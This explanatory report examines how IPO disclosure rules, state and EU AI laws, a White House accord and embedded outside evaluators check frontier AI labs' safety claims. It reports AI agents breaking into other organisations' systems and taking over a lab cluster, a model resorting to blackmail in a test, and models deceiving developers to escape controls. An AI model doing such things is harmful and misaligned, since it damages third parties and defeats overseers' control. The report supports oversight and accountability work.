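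A company also loses very little by adding another page of warnings. Investors expect them, rivals publish them too, and leaving one out could lead to a lawsuit. SEC rules require a short summary when the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, so the regulator evidently knows that few people read them all. Anthropic's ran to 93 pages, and its share sale still set a record.

A risk warning doesn't protect a company if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

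Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake with its agents. It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its warning about "behaviour resembling blackmail" comes closer to making the mistake. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic presented this as a concern about future systems, but in May 2025 Anthropic itself said that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. Investors would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid this result, because it had published it.

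The SEC's staff review a prospectus before the sale, but they are better at checking business claims than safety claims, and they don't run their own tests on Claude. A lawyer who compared the drafts for The Legal 500 found that "The fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" had been cut, and he attributes such cuts to the staff. The definition of one revenue measure also gained caveats, including that it counts money from customers who break Anthropic's usage policy before the company cuts them off. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that the staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims, though not every change between drafts comes from them.

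The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after clearing the offering, which for Anthropic means the second half of December at the earliest. The letters should show whether SEC staff asked Anthropic to support its safety claims with evidence.

### What a listed lab has to report

A listed company has to publish annual and quarterly reports and update its risk factors when they change materially. The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each report. Certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive or the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, also require a separate report, usually within four business days. These events do not include a failed safety test, a delayed model or a pause in training.

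Federal law also doesn't require a company to announce every material fact as soon as it learns of it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. Nasdaq's rules require companies to disclose material news promptly, but shareholders generally can't sue to enforce them. If Anthropic had been listed when it froze changes to its main training environments in April 2026, it could probably have waited for its next quarterly report to disclose the freeze, and could have omitted it if its lawyers had judged it immaterial.

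Investors also find it harder to sue over statements made after the prospectus. They have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless, and forecasts have a legal protection that Congress withheld from those in the prospectus. People who bought their shares on the market may also be unable to use the stricter 1933 law, because they have to show that their shares came from the offering. Employees could sell some of their existing shares from the first day, so these quickly mixed with shares from the offering.

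### When a lab's agent breaks into someone else's computers

The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 that requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. The rule was written with hackers in mind, but the SEC explained that accidents can count too. To qualify, an incident must occur on or through the company's information systems and endanger those systems or the information on them.

The three break-ins by Claude that Anthropic disclosed in July probably met only the first condition. The agents acted through systems that Anthropic used, but the computers they endangered belonged to other organisations. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover harm that a company's agent does only to others. It could apply if an agent broke into a cloud service where the lab kept its own data, because "information systems" includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own.

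If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to decide whether its July incident was material, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also taken over one of OpenAI's own research clusters and endangered its systems. The rule would have covered the incident because of that takeover, although the public was more worried about the break-in at Hugging Face. A listed company that was broken into would have to consider making its own report.

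The four-day limit runs from the day the company decides that an incident is material, not the day it happens. The company has to decide without unreasonable delay, but the four days won't begin if a manager sees signs of an incident and doesn't understand them. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI between the first signs in late May and 20 July. The US attorney general can also allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

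Anthropic wasn't bound by the rule, but it disclosed its cases about as quickly as the rule would have required. It had found all three by Friday 24 July. If it had decided that day that they were material, it would have had until Thursday 30 July to report them, and it told the public on that Thursday.

A lab might still have to tell investors about harm to others if a victim's lawsuit were material, or if silence would make an earlier statement about its secure test environments misleading. In both cases the duty depends on how the harm affects the lab's business, so a trillion-dollar lab might never have to tell its shareholders about a break-in that badly harmed a small company.

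California's SB 53 deals with AI accidents more directly. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, though the reports are confidential. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposed some data might not qualify.

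### What the quiet period silenced

A company planning a share sale cannot legally promote the shares before it has filed a prospectus. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It made the announcement under Rule 135, which allows only a few basic facts about a planned offering. Anthropic added little except that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price. Companies usually stay cautious about public statements until 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic means 14 December.

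If a lab found a serious danger while preparing to go public, its lawyers might tell everyone to keep quiet about it for months, which could be a problem for safety.

Amodei's statements in September suggest that the rules allow general warnings about AI. He published his call to pace AI development on 12 September, more than three months after the confidential submission. The same month, he warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, Boston 25 News reported. Anthropic also answered Jacob Coxon's accusations in public, pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger was also able to say that AI might kill everyone.

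The lawyers probably allowed this because the rules are aimed at promotion, and a warning that the product could be deadly doesn't look much like promotion. The rules also let a company keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives its customers, which should cover most system cards. However, some analysts thought the warnings were meant to impress investors. If so, Amodei's essay was closer to the publicity the law restricts than it seemed.

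The quiet period did stop Anthropic from answering some specific questions. When the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik asked about the prospectus, including its promises to humanity, the company cited quiet-period rules and declined to comment. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, was taking questions from large investors in San Francisco before the prospectus was public. The law allows such meetings with big institutions, so a pension fund could ask about safety in private during this period.

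### Lawsuits, share prices and secrets

Fear of lawsuits could have a more lasting effect than the quiet period. Suppose a researcher at a listed lab writes in an internal memo that a model "is not safe to release", and the lab releases it after making repairs. If the share price later falls for some other reason, investors' lawyers will probably demand the memo and quote that line. The lab's lawyers know this, so they may ask researchers to discuss such worries by phone or use milder words. The people deciding on the next release would then have a less accurate record of researchers' concerns.

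The same fear can also lead a company to say more. In September The State of AI, a small news website, pointed out that Anthropic would soon have to describe its risks in a document that its officers and directors sign. Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, had just put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent, and a prospectus that ignored the danger would have contradicted him. That may be why Anthropic's lawyers included the words "within our organization". If so, staff who speak in public can make it harder for a company to leave a danger out of its filings.

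A company that does military work can leave classified information out of its filings. It instead files a statement from the government department concerned saying that the material is classified, and it can rely on that statement if investors complain about the omission. This is sensible, but it means that the department buying the work may also decide what shareholders learn about the contract.

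Classified work could hide evidence about safety from investors, though it can't hide much of Anthropic's revenue, because government contracts bring in so little of it. If Claude misidentified targets in a secret operation because of a fault that is also in the commercial version, Anthropic couldn't describe the operation. It could still tell investors that it had found a fault in how Claude reads images, unless the fault itself was classified. In that case, shareholders and commercial customers might go on trusting a model that the company knew to be unreliable.

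### Information for investors or for everyone

Stavros Gadinis expects a listing to bring out more information because many more people will ask questions, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. He has a good case on factual matters. Before the listing, Anthropic could exaggerate the length of a training pause in a blog post at little legal risk, but the same exaggeration in its prospectus could have led to legal claims worth billions.

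Chakravorti replies that a prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders, but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He has assembled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, and he wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to the prospectus. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but he says Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than the results.

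Some of his examples are weak criticisms of this filing. He cites a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing text, but does not suggest that Anthropic was responsible for either. His general point is stronger. The company admits that the effects of regular AI use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", but it mentions them because they could harm the business. If a product made a million people slightly worse at their jobs and none of them sued or stopped paying, the company would have no reason to mention the harm in a prospectus.

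A Public Risk Statement published alongside the prospectus would help only if someone could challenge it. Shareholders can sue over a false prospectus, but the public has no similar right over a false statement about public benefit. Without such a right or an outside check, the statement could easily become another list of good intentions that no one can enforce.

Gadinis is probably right that what Anthropic states as fact will become more reliable, and Chakravorti is right that investors' questions will not cover every danger. But the law also gives the company a reason to state fewer facts about safety, which could reduce the benefit Gadinis expects.

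Anthropic should publish its first results as a listed company early in 2027, and its first annual report is due by the end of March. The report would improve on the prospectus if it gave the dates when each major model went on sale and when the required safeguards began working. Investors who bought in the November offering have up to three years to sue over the prospectus, but only one year after they discover, or should have discovered, a false statement. Discovering a false claim about safety will often depend on whether anyone outside the company has been able to check it.

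## The White House accord, audit laws and embedded evaluators: who checks a lab's claims

Outsiders, including evaluators invited by the labs and officials with legal powers, now check what frontier labs say about safety. A check is worth more if the lab doesn't choose or pay the checker, if the checker can see the evidence and publish what it finds, and if a bad finding has consequences.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What it may see | May it publish? | What follows a bad finding |
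|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The lab | Left to the lab | Left to the lab | Left to the lab | A board committee should see that the lab fixes it |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | Yes, with narrow redactions | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, with redactions and other limits | OpenAI decides, but a committee of its foundation can halt a release |
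| British and American government testers | The government, if the lab cooperates | Taxpayers | What the lab agrees to share | Sometimes | They can't block a release |
| California's SB 53 | The state | Taxpayers | Published policies and incident reports, and more in a lawsuit | In court | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission | The Commission | Taxpayers | Documents, the model and its source code | Within confidentiality rules | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |

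So far, the evaluators who see the models most closely have no power over releases, and the officials with legal powers rely heavily on what labs tell them.

### What six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows President Trump's order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

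The one-page accord asks each company to monitor its models and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team, and then an external auditor or evaluator, should check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could hire an undemanding evaluator, show it very little, and still say it had complied.

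Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could gain some legal force indirectly, because investors might sue a listed company that falsely told them it was complying. A company can avoid that risk by saying little about the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had board-level safety committees and had promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added few new commitments for them. It added more for a signatory such as xAI, which had promised less.

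The clearest results since then are the evaluation programmes that Anthropic announced in October and OpenAI announced in November. Both companies cited the accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work. An executive order of the same date gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence.

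### From September's promises to October's terms

Outside experts used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators inside the labs, with the same access as employees.

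Amodei and Altman both promised something like this in September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

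The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets would be an attractive target.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

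Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, so METR's main protection is the embarrassment this would cause Anthropic.

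### A public report and its private version

An earlier project shows what evaluators can achieve on such terms. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

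The difference could matter a lot, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can apply once AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

METR read both versions and spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

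METR itself estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The likely range was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he replied that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown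 Calls* (2026) quotes him. His second reason is a good one, since a recipe for faster AI research would add to the danger METR was describing. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how many were needed for safety.

Two weeks before its listing, Anthropic let METR publish a finding that made Anthropic's public report look too reassuring. This is the best evidence so far that outside reviewers can correct a lab. But the finding did not automatically trigger a delay or any other consequence. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the share sale went ahead.

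### OpenAI's assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the project was less extensive than METR had proposed.

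Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment and that OpenAI had to approve the staff it sent. It has access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

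Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says it is useful but looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

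Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that the monitors were switched off during a weekend training run. Unless OpenAI has approved the engineer in advance, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing the claim with the engineer in any depth. Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A careful reader could then tell that something was missing without learning that the monitors had been off.

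These limits are hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's much stronger pledge.

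One advantage of OpenAI's programme is that Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release, so it could act on an alarming finding about an unreleased model even if the public never heard of it.

Lack of time may limit assessors as much as lack of access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents were often wrong or overconfident. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, though the researchers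 said their main conclusions remained. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. Donors cover its other costs, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A lab therefore can't punish METR by cancelling a fee, but the lab could still refuse to invite METR back.

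Donations may also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged a large part of their shares to charity, and some will probably want to support AI safety. If that money reached organisations that evaluate Anthropic, their budgets would depend partly on its share price. Evaluators could avoid this by refusing gifts from people with a stake in the labs they examine, but that would exclude some of the richest donors in the field.

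### State and European laws

California's SB 53 is binding on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

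California's attorney general could sue a lab that wrongly claimed on its website that a filter for questions about biological weapons was working, even if no investor had lost money. This helps people who don't own shares. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so it would take at least 8,000 violations for the fines to match the $8 billion in sales that a three-month delay might cost Anthropic. A lab would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

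SB 53 also doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year from 2028. California's two laws of 2026 concern the auditors and certifiers themselves. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct. Without such rules, mandatory audits could create a market for lenient auditors.

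New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can demand documents, ask for the source code, and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe.

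The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so a fine based on it could not exceed about $138 million. If the last quarter of 2026 merely matches the third, the limit will rise to about $1.5 billion next year. That would be a serious penalty, but a company growing this fast can expect a fine based on last year's revenue to be small relative to this year's.

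California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which no invited evaluator can do.

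### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test frontier models. They employ specialists and can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hacking that private evaluators lack. They usually depend on agreements with the labs for early access to models.

The British institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unauthorised attacks than an earlier model, which OpenAI can't have welcomed. The institute could publish this at little financial risk because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's money. But it relies on OpenAI to keep sharing models, and the British government has signed agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic on using AI in public services.

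CAISI's best-known critical report, from September 2025, found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were less capable than American ones and much easier to trick into following malicious instructions. The findings may well be right, but they also suited a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. An equally blunt report about an American lab with a Pentagon contract would be better evidence of CAISI's independence.

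### Washington's conflicts of interest

The US government has more roles in this industry than any lab does. It buys models, tests them, investigates the companies that make them, and is fighting one of those companies in court.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models, whether the results are good or bad, because CAISI's staff work for the president who ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon says Anthropic's products are a risk. If CAISI found a new version of Claude unusually reliable, Anthropic's lawyers could quote the result against the Pentagon, while a bad result would help the Pentagon. CAISI's staff may report honestly, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone has altered a finding.

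Labs that the Pentagon likes face a different conflict, because a military customer wants a model that rarely refuses, and safety testers look for requests that the model should refuse but doesn't. If CAISI found a serious fault in a model already running on classified networks, publishing the finding would embarrass both the Pentagon and the supplier, and might help an enemy.

On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, and it enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which could cover false claims about safety. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company has also broken a specific rule. The FTC also enforces competition law, so it could challenge the coordinated slowdown that Amodei has proposed.

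Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which makes it harder to regard the agency as independent of him. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The federal government could therefore weaken the states' checks on the labs while its own checks rely on a voluntary accord. State officials have political ambitions too, but they aren't major customers of the labs, as the Pentagon is.

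### What financial auditing can teach

Accountants have faced similar problems. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen risked losing both if it challenged Enron's accounts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the partners in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The audited company still pays the auditor, so the conflict remains, but the law made auditors less likely to overlook a problem to protect other business with the same company.

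AI evaluators could adopt most of these rules now. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Clubic reports that they also shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is to evaluate Claude, fits this standard awkwardly. In December 2025 Accenture announced that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and help businesses adopt it, so a damning report from Faculty could make Claude harder for Accenture to sell.

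Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a similar question. Helping to debug a training run and judging the trained model's safety are both useful, but a company that did both would be assessing its own work. Labs could also let a committee of independent directors choose the evaluators, whereas the accord only calls for such a committee to receive the evaluators' reports.

The comparison with financial auditing fails because a model's safety is harder to measure than a company's profit. Two competent accountants with the same invoices and accounting rules should arrive at nearly the same profit, but two competent evaluators might test the same model differently and get different results, particularly if it recognises some of the tests. Even if both found that the model deceived users once in 10,000 tasks, they would have no agreed rule for deciding whether that was acceptable. A safety certificate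 would therefore mean much less than a clean set of accounts.

Evaluators can still check many of the factual claims labs make, such as when a filter began working, how long a training pause lasted, how many chips safety researchers used, and whether monitors covered every agent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. This would make it much harder for a lab to mislead the public about what it had done, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

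Financial auditors also have more power than today's evaluators because a listed American company can't properly file its annual report without an audit. If the auditor refuses to sign, investors find out quickly and the company may eventually lose its listing. OpenAI or Anthropic can release a model in the United States even if every embedded evaluator objects.
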